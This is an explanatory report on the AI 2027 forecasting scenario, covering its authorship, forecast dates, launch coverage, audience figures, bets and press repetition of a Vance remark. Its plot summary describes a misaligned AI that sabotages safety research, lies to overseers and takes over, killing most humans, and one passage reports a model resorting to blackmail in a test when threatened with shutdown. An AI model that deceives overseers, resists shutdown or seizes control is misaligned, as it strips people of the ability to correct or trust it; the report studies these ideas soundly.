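# How the AI 2027 scenario reached millions of people, and how its later revisions were reported

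## What AI 2027 forecast, and how firmly

AI 2027 is a scenario, written as a month-by-month history of the near future, in which artificial intelligence overtakes the best humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, put it online on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution", and tried to show with dates and figures how this might happen. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending, in which AI systems take over and kill almost everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control of them. Five research supplements give the reasoning on timelines (when AI will reach a stated level of ability), takeoff (how fast it improves after that), computing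 power, security, and the goals AI systems might acquire.

Newspapers, podcasts and a YouTube adaptation brought the scenario to millions of people over the next twenty months, while its authors moved their forecast dates later and then earlier. Judging how well the press reported those changes requires knowing what the authors expected in April 2025 and how sure they were, neither of which the title conveys well.

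### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland described how they divided the work in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. He wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts. Alexander put in the fewest hours of the five but rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

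The AI 2027 team drafted the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, and did this many times. After finishing the race ending, they returned to the branch point and wrote a more hopeful one. They say they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

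The authors start their tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the scenario because it is the last moment in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". This is just after a US company has automated coding and China has stolen the model. Most of what readers remember (the scheming AI, the committee vote, the bioweapons) comes later. In the exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the arrival of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists among past participants.

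Only some of the AI 2027 supplements supplied material for the story. Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the scenario, and that the authors picked the AIs' goals from a list of hypotheses that became the goals supplement. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They influenced the spacing between milestones, but mainly they explained the authors' reasoning, because moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a large rewrite. The 2027 date was therefore not the output of a model.

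Nearly every later account of AI 2027 mentions Kokotajlo's blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" and his break with OpenAI. The post, published in August 2021, told the story of AI year by year up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting models that reason in written steps, greater use of computing power on each answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. They also concede that it "got many things wrong". *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists some of the misses: the US restricted chip exports in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not come. These two assessments are decent evidence of Kokotajlo's foresight but don't measure it, because his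 collaborators wrote them and the last part of the period he forecast was still to come. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. The job limited what he could say in public, and a promised sequel about 2027 and beyond never appeared. He left in 2024 in a split that the New York Times covered, called for more transparency from the leading AI companies, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

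### The story

In the first two years of the scenario, 2025 and 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) order food and total up spreadsheets, often badly, while less visible ones write more and more code. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, represents whichever real firm is ahead. It builds the largest datacentres in the world and designs its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 model speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China, short of chips, gathers its AI research around a firm called DeepCent. By the end of 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

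In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the learned numbers that make up the model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about fifty times human speed and make a year's algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it aims different from those its makers wrote down. The company's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. DeepCent is two months behind. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

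In the race ending, the vote is 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes indispensable to officials, and the arms race with China gives both countries a reason to build robot factories very quickly. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal under which a joint successor replaces them. By mid-2030 that system decides the remaining humans are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

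In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, and shuts it down. OpenBrain rebuilds from an older model that reasons in readable English, and the President gives the company most of its US rivals' computing power to protect its lead. It builds an aligned superintelligence in April 2028, which makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. Poverty disappears, many diseases become curable, and a bloodless coup ends Communist rule in China. A small group of executives and officials keeps control of the AIs.

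The authors wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them. They had more trouble with the slowdown ending. Lifland recalled trying to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but he could not find geopolitical circumstances that made it believable. AI 2027 also warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

### The milestones

The authors date the climb by four levels of ability, which Kokotajlo and colleagues place as follows in the race ending.

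| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
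| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

*Timelines Forecast*, a supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), defines the superhuman coder more strictly. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

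The authors' later forecasts use two more terms. The Automated Coder (AC) also marks the full automation of coding, but it is a "somewhat weaker milestone", according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, so AC and SC dates are not directly comparable. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors mean TED-AI when they give dates for their own forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

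### Most likely year and median date

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years, and there are several ways to summarize it as one date. The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be years apart. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone, made in early 2025.

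| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| 2031 | 7% | 73% |
| 2032 | 5% | 78% |
| 2033 | 4% | 82% |
| 2034 | 3% | 85% |
| 2035 | 3% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | |

The most likely single year for the milestone to arrive is 2027, which makes it the mode. But that year has only an 18% probability, and the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of it is 30%, so the forecaster thinks 2027 will probably end without the milestone. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2029, which makes 2029 the median. The median is later than the mode because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. This forecaster could truthfully tell one interviewer "2027" and another "2029", and a reader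 of both interviews would wrongly conclude that the forecast had slipped by two years.

A third number can be mistaken for a median. A forecasting model runs thousands of times with different values for its uncertain inputs and produces a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the median of that spread from the date given by a median-parameter run, in which every input is set to its own median. The two dates can differ considerably. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs to get a number of years, and each input is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6. With both inputs at their median, the answer is 2 × 2 = 4 years. But the nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6, 12, 12 and 36, so the median is 6 years.

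### What the authors expected in April 2025

When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 since late 2022, including when drafting began in January 2024, and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before launch. Lifland's had moved earlier, from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year and 2032 by December. The same research seems to have narrowed the gap between them. Kokotajlo said the main reason for moving later was the argument that Lifland and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing for the timelines supplement. Lifland moved earlier partly because early versions of the timelines model predicted AGI sooner than expected.

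That model comes in two versions. One starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, judged by how long they take people. In March 2025 the figure was about 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and Lifland's central estimate was that it doubled every four and a half months. Lifland thought it might have to reach ten years, on METR's type of task, before AI was a superhuman coder. That would require about 16 doublings, which would take six years at a steady pace, until 2031. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about three years, until 2028. (This calculation leaves out the model's further adjustments for cost, speed and AI's own help with research.) Lifland gave the steady and accelerating curves a 45% chance each, and a slowing one 10%. The data at the time could hardly settle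 whether growth was steady or accelerating, though the answer changed the forecast by about three years. The other version starts from the predicted date when AI will have mastered a set of research engineering tests, and adds time for each gap between those tests and real work.

With Lifland's inputs, the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, but Lifland did not fully believe those dates. The table below shows the forecasters' own estimates, which Lifland and Jurkovic published and which allow for what the model might miss. Each forecaster gives a 10% chance to a date before the range and a 10% chance to a date after it.

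| Forecaster | Median for the superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (three professional forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland then added a year to get from automated coding to AGI, which gave 2031. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these medians but inside or at the edge of every range. Within weeks, Lifland had responded to criticism by moving the model's outputs later, to 2029 and 2030.

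### Where the site said so, and why 2027 stayed

The opening page of the site called the scenario "our best guess" at launch, but the authors added in a footnote that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* preserves this original wording. The footnote gave no years. The timelines supplement gave some, but only for the superhuman coder. The project later specified that the medians had ranged from 2028 to 2035, and in November 2025 it moved the caveat that they were later than the scenario into the foreword.

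AI 2027 puts other caveats in expandable boxes throughout the story. At the end of 2026, it says that the story up to that point relies on extrapolated trends and that what follows is much less predictable. At the branch point, it compares the forecasting task to guessing the moves of a far better chess player. In one box, it calls the pace of progress during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, "roughly our median guess", but says progress could be up to five times slower or faster. That estimate is for how long the progress takes once it begins, but a quick reader could easily take it to mean that 2027 was the median date.

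Alexander was blunter in the Astral Codex Ten post, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move this fast, reported Kokotajlo's shift from 2027 to 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning faster than about four in five possibilities. This is compatible with calling 2027 the mode. In the invented forecast above, an arrival in mid-2027 would be earlier than about 79% of the possibilities, but 2027 is still the most likely year.

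Alexander gave two reasons for keeping the date: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave a consistent account on AXRP. He said the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing started, and that the median then moved later, but the rest of the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The year in the title therefore partly reflects the forecast at the time of the first draft. That seems defensible for a story, which has to happen on some date, but most people would only ever see the year in the title, not the other likely years.

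Some parts of the scenario were even less certain than the date. Lifland said the team tried to give its most likely view on the large questions (timing, misalignment, government involvement) and then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the particular goals that Agent-4 ends up with.

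## April 2025: the launch in newspapers, newsletters and podcasts

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, the same day as a New York Times column, a newsletter announcement and two long podcast interviews about it. Over the next three weeks, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the scenario on more podcasts, whose audiences ranged from national security lawyers to conservative talk radio listeners. YouTubers and bloggers also covered it on their own initiative.

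### What the authors arranged beforehand

The AI Futures Project says hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication. It thanks some of them by name, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of the current approach to it. Austin Chen saw a preview and was "a bit unimpressed" because too many people seemed to have had a hand in the writing and design, he wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project (2025) page at Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. He thought the launch version was much more polished.

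Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, designed and built the site with the authors. Kokotajlo told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the scenario was published as a website partly so that a side panel could update figures, such as the speed of AI research, as the reader moved through the story.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had access before the launch. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), his column as reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, includes a photograph of Kokotajlo and Lifland in their Berkeley office on 27 March, a week before the site went live. Roose describes a visit there at which Kokotajlo wrote the four milestones on a whiteboard. The early access also gave Roose time to find a critic for the column, which was the first newspaper coverage of AI 2027. Ali Farhadi,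 who runs the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, read the report and told Roose that it didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence".

### Launch day

The column brought the scenario to general newspaper readers in the US and, through syndication, abroad. Alexander announced it to readers of Astral Codex Ten, many of whom already followed AI and forecasting. He had been volunteering on the writing and publicity since October 2024. He said he hoped his celebrity would get people to pay attention to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor brought on to discuss a famine alongside an aid expert. The team also answered readers' questions on Astral Codex Ten.

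Kokotajlo and Alexander promoted the scenario on Patel's podcast, which has a following among people who work in AI or watch it closely. The episode, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), runs for three hours and four minutes and was Alexander's first podcast appearance. In his introduction, Patel said his guests had launched AI 2027 that day, but he had plainly known about it for a while. He said that in conversations before the interview he had changed his mind three or four times about whether AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by speeding up its own development.

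The Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2025) came out on the same day, so its hosts, the poker champion Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov, almost certainly recorded it before the site was public. It is half as long and covers different topics, mainly war games and Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI. The show notes link to the scenario as "Daniel's new Predictions".

### The next three weeks

The YouTube channel AI Explained was among the first to respond. Its host, Philip, ended *AI CEO*, a video from about 7 April, with a sceptical review of AI 2027. He admired the authors for putting dates on their predictions. The scenario describes a model in early 2027 that could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Philip predicted that even in 2030 no model would be able to do this reliably and without human help, and promised to admit he was wrong if one could by February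 2027.

*Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), an episode of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, came out on 11 April. Roose hosts the podcast with the journalist Casey Newton, and this was the news organisation's second coverage of the scenario in just over a week. The opening segment was about President Trump's tariffs. Roose said AI 2027 had already attracted a lot of attention in AI and policy circles. He had shown it to a prominent AI researcher, who took it for an April Fool's joke.

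On the podcast, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. In Roose's column the week before, Kokotajlo's prediction that AI would be better than humans at everything by about the same date had no percentage attached, so podcast listeners got a much better idea of how unsure he was.

Roose also asked Kokotajlo whether publicity was a good idea. Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had argued that a vivid story about disaster could help bring it about. Kokotajlo told Hard Fork that the team had worried about this since the project's first day. He thought earlier warnings about AGI might have sped up its development by drawing investors to the field, and he feared AI 2027 could do something similar. He called the decision to publish a gamble, but he preferred to tell everyone what he expected rather than rely on private negotiations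 among a few well-placed people.

*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) came out on 15 April on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication for lawyers and national security specialists. Unlike the launch-day interviews, this one was scheduled so quickly that the host, Kevin Frazier, by his account, listened to part of the report at 1.25 times normal speed while out running.

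Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, interviewed Kokotajlo for a very different audience. Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), a write-up of the interview from 24 April, covers the race to build superintelligence and Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving OpenAI. It gives his job title at the AI Futures Project but does not mention AI 2027.

People also discussed AI 2027 without its authors taking part, and Kokotajlo and colleagues collected examples in a blog post a few weeks after launch. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, summarised the scenario on their podcast Risky Business and argued about whether an AI could manipulate people. A YouTuber named Wes went through it page by page, asked viewers what they thought, and got 575 comments. The host of Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger of AI, called it a masterpiece but thought it did not go far enough. A video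 of an anime character dancing in front of the site's side panel played at a San Francisco bar during an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

### How many people it reached

Audience figures exist for only a few of these appearances.

| Date in 2025 | Where | Main audience | Audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | AI 2027 website | Anyone following a link | Almost 1 million visitors in the first weeks |
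| 3 April | New York Times column | General newspaper readers | – |
| 3 April | Astral Codex Ten | Readers interested in AI and forecasting | – |
| 3 April | Patel | People who follow AI closely | 166,000 views in the first weeks |
| 3 April | The Win-Win Podcast | People interested in games and competition | – |
| About 7 April | *AI CEO* | People who follow new AI models | – |
| 11 April | Hard Fork | General technology listeners | – |
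| 15 April | Lawfare podcast | Lawyers and security specialists | – |
| By 24 April | Glenn Beck's programme | Conservative talk audience | "Millions", for the programme as a whole |

The figure for Beck is the weakest. It comes from a promotional biography beside The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators* on a radio station's website. It describes Beck's general following, so nobody can tell from it how many people heard Kokotajlo.

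The website and interview figures come from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote that almost a million people had visited the page and 166,000 had watched the interview with Patel. Both statements are a little stronger than the counts support. Web statistics usually count browsers, so a person who opens the site on a phone and later on a laptop can appear as two visitors. More importantly, someone who leaves after ten seconds counts the same as someone who reads both endings. Philip said the scenario had taken him a few hours, and even Frazier, who was about to interview two of its authors, had to fit it around his exercise. Many visitors probably read only part of it, though a visitor count can't show how many. Likewise, a YouTube view doesn't show how much of the three-hour interview someone watched, and the YouTube count leaves out people who listened on podcast apps.

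Others soon repeated the estimate of a million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, used it without a new measurement to introduce a later interview with Kokotajlo. Philip had spoken of "millions and millions of views online" only days after launch. He gave no source, and unless he was including social media posts, his figure is hard to reconcile with the authors' smaller one from weeks later.

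Later counts are higher. Glasp, a site that stores video transcripts, lists 333,200 views for the Patel interview, twice the early figure. Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, a December 2025 appeal for donations, put the website's traffic for the year at about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views. Habryka leads Lightcone and was making a case for its influence, but he had access to the statistics. If his figure and the authors' are comparable, about four-fifths of the site's 2025 visitors arrived after the opening weeks, though the launch may have led some of them there indirectly.

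Even so, the response was around the 90th percentile of what Lifland had thought possible, he told AXRP. He said it was mostly positive, including from people who disagreed with the forecast but found it worth reading.

### Bets and prizes

To encourage detailed debate about the scenario, the AI Futures Project promised $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on a forecast important enough to have altered the story substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited people who disagreed with a forecast to propose a bet. Kokotajlo told Hard Fork that this came partly from his background in the rationalist community, an online movement that values making predictions and backing them with money. Within eight days of launch, dozens of people had reported typos and other possible mistakes, and he had a backlog.

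Many people offered bets. By the time of their blog post, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two:

- Diego Basch bet that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The loser pays $100, and Guillermo Rauch is the judge.
- Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". If AI 2027 is at least as accurate as of April 2028, Kulveit pays the team $800. If not, the team pays Kulveit $100. The judges will come from a list made up of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time.

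The stakes are small, but the terms are some evidence of how confident the team was. Basch's bet is at even odds, so the team should want it only if they think a superhuman coder is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2028. That is consistent with Kokotajlo's 50% chance by the end of 2027, but under Lifland's published median of 2030, the team should expect to lose.

In Kulveit's bet, the team risks $100 to win $800, which is worth doing if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of being as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier post, the forecast that had made his name. The team member who wrote the announcement disagreed with Kokotajlo about this bet and complained that at those odds they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means the team member thought the chance was below one in nine. The remark was partly a joke, but it is consistent with the scenario's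 own warnings, and few newspaper readers would have guessed that someone on the team had such doubts.

The team soon found that most of the proposed bets depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for conditional bets about what would follow if one happened.

The prize for alternative scenarios drew a weaker response. A writer called Yitzi produced *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and push the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen, and used it to explain why their median dates were later than their most likely year. Suppose that a crash, a war and serious unrest each have an independent 30% chance. A story built from the most likely events leaves out all three, but the chance of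 at least one delay is about 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Lifland was still disappointed more than a year later. He told AXRP that the alternative scenarios had been less exciting than the team had hoped, and that little high-quality work had built on AI 2027, given how much attention it got. Writing the scenario had taken the team about a year, and money and an open invitation were apparently not enough to get many others to do the same.

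### Replies to critics

Ordinary criticism was more common, and Kokotajlo and colleagues answered much of it in the same blog post. Some objections were about the world outside the AI companies. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI datacentre by 15–17% or more. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted the figure but thought it would delay AGI by a few months at most, because the computation used for the largest AI models was growing about fourfold each year. The arithmetic supports them, since at that rate only about six weeks of growth would make up for a 17% rise in costs. They conceded that a full recession might matter more.

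Philip had questioned one of the scenario's smaller predictions, that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. He thought the number would be much higher once AI could hack computers and copy itself. The authors stood by 4%, arguing that the most frightening abilities would stay secret. They also argued that the poll barely moves even for issues that worry many people, since climate change had scored 1% the month before.

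Steve Newman questioned how much AI could speed up research, which was central to the forecast. AI 2027 estimated that getting to superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, but its scenario gets there in about one. Newman pointed out that this would require nearly every part of the research to speed up enormously. If 5% of the work stayed at human speed, for instance, the whole could never go more than 20 times faster. The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at every part of the job, no part has to stay at human speed. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a very important limit, but that Newman had not made that argument. In April 2025, nobody could settle the narrower question that remained, of how far better-chosen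 experiments can make up for a lack of chips.

The authors conceded more about the timelines model. Peter Johnson complained that its accelerating version was so powerful that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. They admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clearer how heavily the results depended on it. But they still thought accelerating progress was a real possibility, and said their views rested more on the other version of the model. Lifland later told AXRP that Johnson's comments had led him to find problems in the timelines model.

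### Talks and exercises

In the first few weeks, team members also gave talks to smaller audiences at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation in Washington. The team gives no attendance figures, and describes its talks only as "well-attended" on the AI Futures Project's fundraising page. OpenAI is the most surprising host, given how publicly Kokotajlo had left the company a year earlier.

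The scenario also reached people through the tabletop exercise, which the AI Futures Project had run about 35 times by then. The project reported that demand came entirely through word of mouth from satisfied participants, two of whom said the exercise had caused them to change careers. Each session had at most 14 players, so 35 sessions would have reached fewer than 500 people, far fewer than the website did. But the project cared about who took part. It planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington in May 2025, and if they went well it hoped to reach hundreds of people in the capital by the end of the year.

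## May 2025: the New York Times interview and Vice President Vance's mention

Six weeks after the launch, AI 2027 returned to the New York Times, this time in the opinion section. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for his new podcast, Interesting Times, on 15 May 2025. On 21 May he released an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned in passing that he had read a paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests. Journalists were still repeating the remark in July 2026, but their versions differ on what Vance said.

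### Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo

Douthat told Kokotajlo that he had read the scenario quickly when it came out and spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts before tariffs, the new pope and his children distracted him. In the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo said before explaining the plot that AI 2027 was one scenario and a best guess, and that he currently thought it would be "more like 2028 instead of 2027". His median had been 2028 since February, although the headlines still used 2027 and a listener could easily have thought he had just changed his mind.

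Douthat and Kokotajlo talked first about jobs. Kokotajlo expected coding to be among the first to go, because AI companies were concentrating on it. He agreed with Douthat that most other jobs would be safe for 18 months. Each job that AI takes over makes some product cheaper, so the economy booms. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost their jobs found new ones. Kokotajlo thought this would stop with AGI, which could do the new jobs too. He imagined people protesting, and companies and governments buying them off with handouts.

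Douthat doubted the scenario's speed more than its outcome. Even if a superintelligence could design a robot plumber, someone would still have to find land for the factory, get permits and set up supply chains. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to get from the design to large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. In the Second World War, the US took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories, and he thought superintelligences might turn car factories into robot factories in six months. He expected the government to help by waiving the rules in special economic zones, for fear that China would do it first.

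Kokotajlo also argued that the delay would not matter much politically. If the AIs spend all five years deceiving the White House and the companies, people have longer to change course but still don't know that they need to. This seems only partly right, because more time also gives people more chances to catch an AI lying. In the slowdown ending, humanity survives because people catch Agent-4.

On China, Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine that both countries have superintelligence, but one keeps it locked up while the other uses it in its economy and armed forces. After a year or so, he said, the second country would completely dominate the first and might be able to shoot down its nuclear missiles. He soon added that AI 2027 was a forecast and "not a recommendation".

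Kokotajlo compared a misaligned AI to a call centre worker who seems to want only to solve the customer's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. In the scenario, AIs that do research get good grades for impressive results, and training them to be honest doesn't work well because nobody can look inside them to check whether they are. In the race ending, he said, the company picks an easy fix that only hides the problem. He was uneasy about the better ending too. He expected one to three "armies" of superintelligences, controlled by a chief executive or the White House, and thought the default result would be something like an oligarchy. He said democratic control was possible in principle, as it is for the US Army.

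Douthat thought governments rarely regulate a danger until it has caused a disaster. Kokotajlo agreed, and said this was part of what made the situation so scary, because after this disaster it would be too late. The small lies that chatbots already told would not move politicians to act, but they were useful to researchers, who had a couple of years to look for a lasting fix.

The next day, Douthat's newsletter *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025) gave readers three reasons to take the forecast seriously. Within the week, he asked the vice president what the government would do about it.

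### What Vance said in Rome

Vance was in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. In *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*, an excerpt reprinted by the Australian news site The Nightly, Douthat says he spoke with Vance at the US Embassy to the Vatican after Vance's private audience with the pope. Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) dates that audience to 19 May, four days after the Kokotajlo episode.

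The interview was mostly about immigration, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the part about AI at length in *AI #117*. Vance began with jobs, which he was not very worried about. He said there were more bank tellers now than when cash machines were introduced, and he thought AI would probably give truck drivers better hours and higher wages. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change". Mowshowitz objected, as Kokotajlo had on the podcast, that this reasoning holds only until AI can do the new jobs as well. Vance's views are strange for someone who had read AI 2027 and believed it, since junior programmers in the scenario are in trouble by the end of 2026.

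Vance worried more about teenagers who talk to chatbots instead of dating, a subject he had discussed with the pope that day. He also said the world might wake up "very soon" to find that it had no cybersecurity and that nobody's bank account was safe, or that AI had disrupted communications in space. He said this worried him and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." When Vance said he had not listened to the podcast, Douthat interrupted to say that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist.

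Vance therefore named neither AI 2027 nor Kokotajlo, but there is little doubt that he meant AI 2027. He was talking about AI, Douthat had released a conversation about that paper days earlier, and Douthat replied as though Vance meant it. Douthat interrupted before Vance finished the sentence, so it is unknown how much of the paper Vance had read, when he read it, or what he thought of it. The dangers he had just listed do not include the scenario's central one, that AI systems might deceive the people who run them and take over.

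Douthat raised that danger himself. He asked whether the US government was capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario" (Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films). He began to add that the arms race made this difficult, "for the reasons you've described". Vance said he didn't know. Part of the problem, he said, was that the People's Republic of China might not pause if America did, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

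Vance ended by saying that the US government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but that the Church was, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

### How writers repeated the remark

Many people who came across the interview would not have seen the remark. The excerpt in The Nightly covers immigration and the courts but not AI, and Catholic World Report presented the interview as one about Vance's faith and his views on immigration enforcement. Writers who already followed AI reported the remark.

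Mowshowitz used Vance's mention to encourage people who write long essays, telling them "You'd be surprised who might read it." His other example was Ivanka Trump, who had read *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series on superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He also quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will read something about a subject anyway, and asked his followers whether they would rather it be something they had written or a Vox explainer.

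James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, brought up AI 2027 for a different reason. He was reminded of it when he read that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, had resorted to blackmail in a test when threatened with a fictional shutdown. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis (2025) quoted the exchange as a sign that Washington was starting to pay attention.

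Three better-known outlets repeated the remark later: 80,000 Hours, the Guardian in an article about the authors' forecasts, and Axios in another.

| Date | Who | Wording | Does it rest on Vance's word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mowshowitz | Gives Vance as an example of a surprising reader | No, states it as fact |
| 23 May 2025 | Pethokoukis | "the vice president says he's read it" | Yes |
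| July 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Vance "claims to have read" it | Yes |
| January 2026 | The Guardian | Vance "appeared to reference" it | Makes no claim that he read it |
| July 2026 | Axios | It "was read by" Vance | No, states it as fact |

Accounts of the remark varied in wording. Mowshowitz treated it as a fact in the first few days, the Guardian was more cautious, and Axios used the firmest wording. The last three accounts alone seem to show a claim turning into a fact, but Mowshowitz's early account doesn't fit that pattern.

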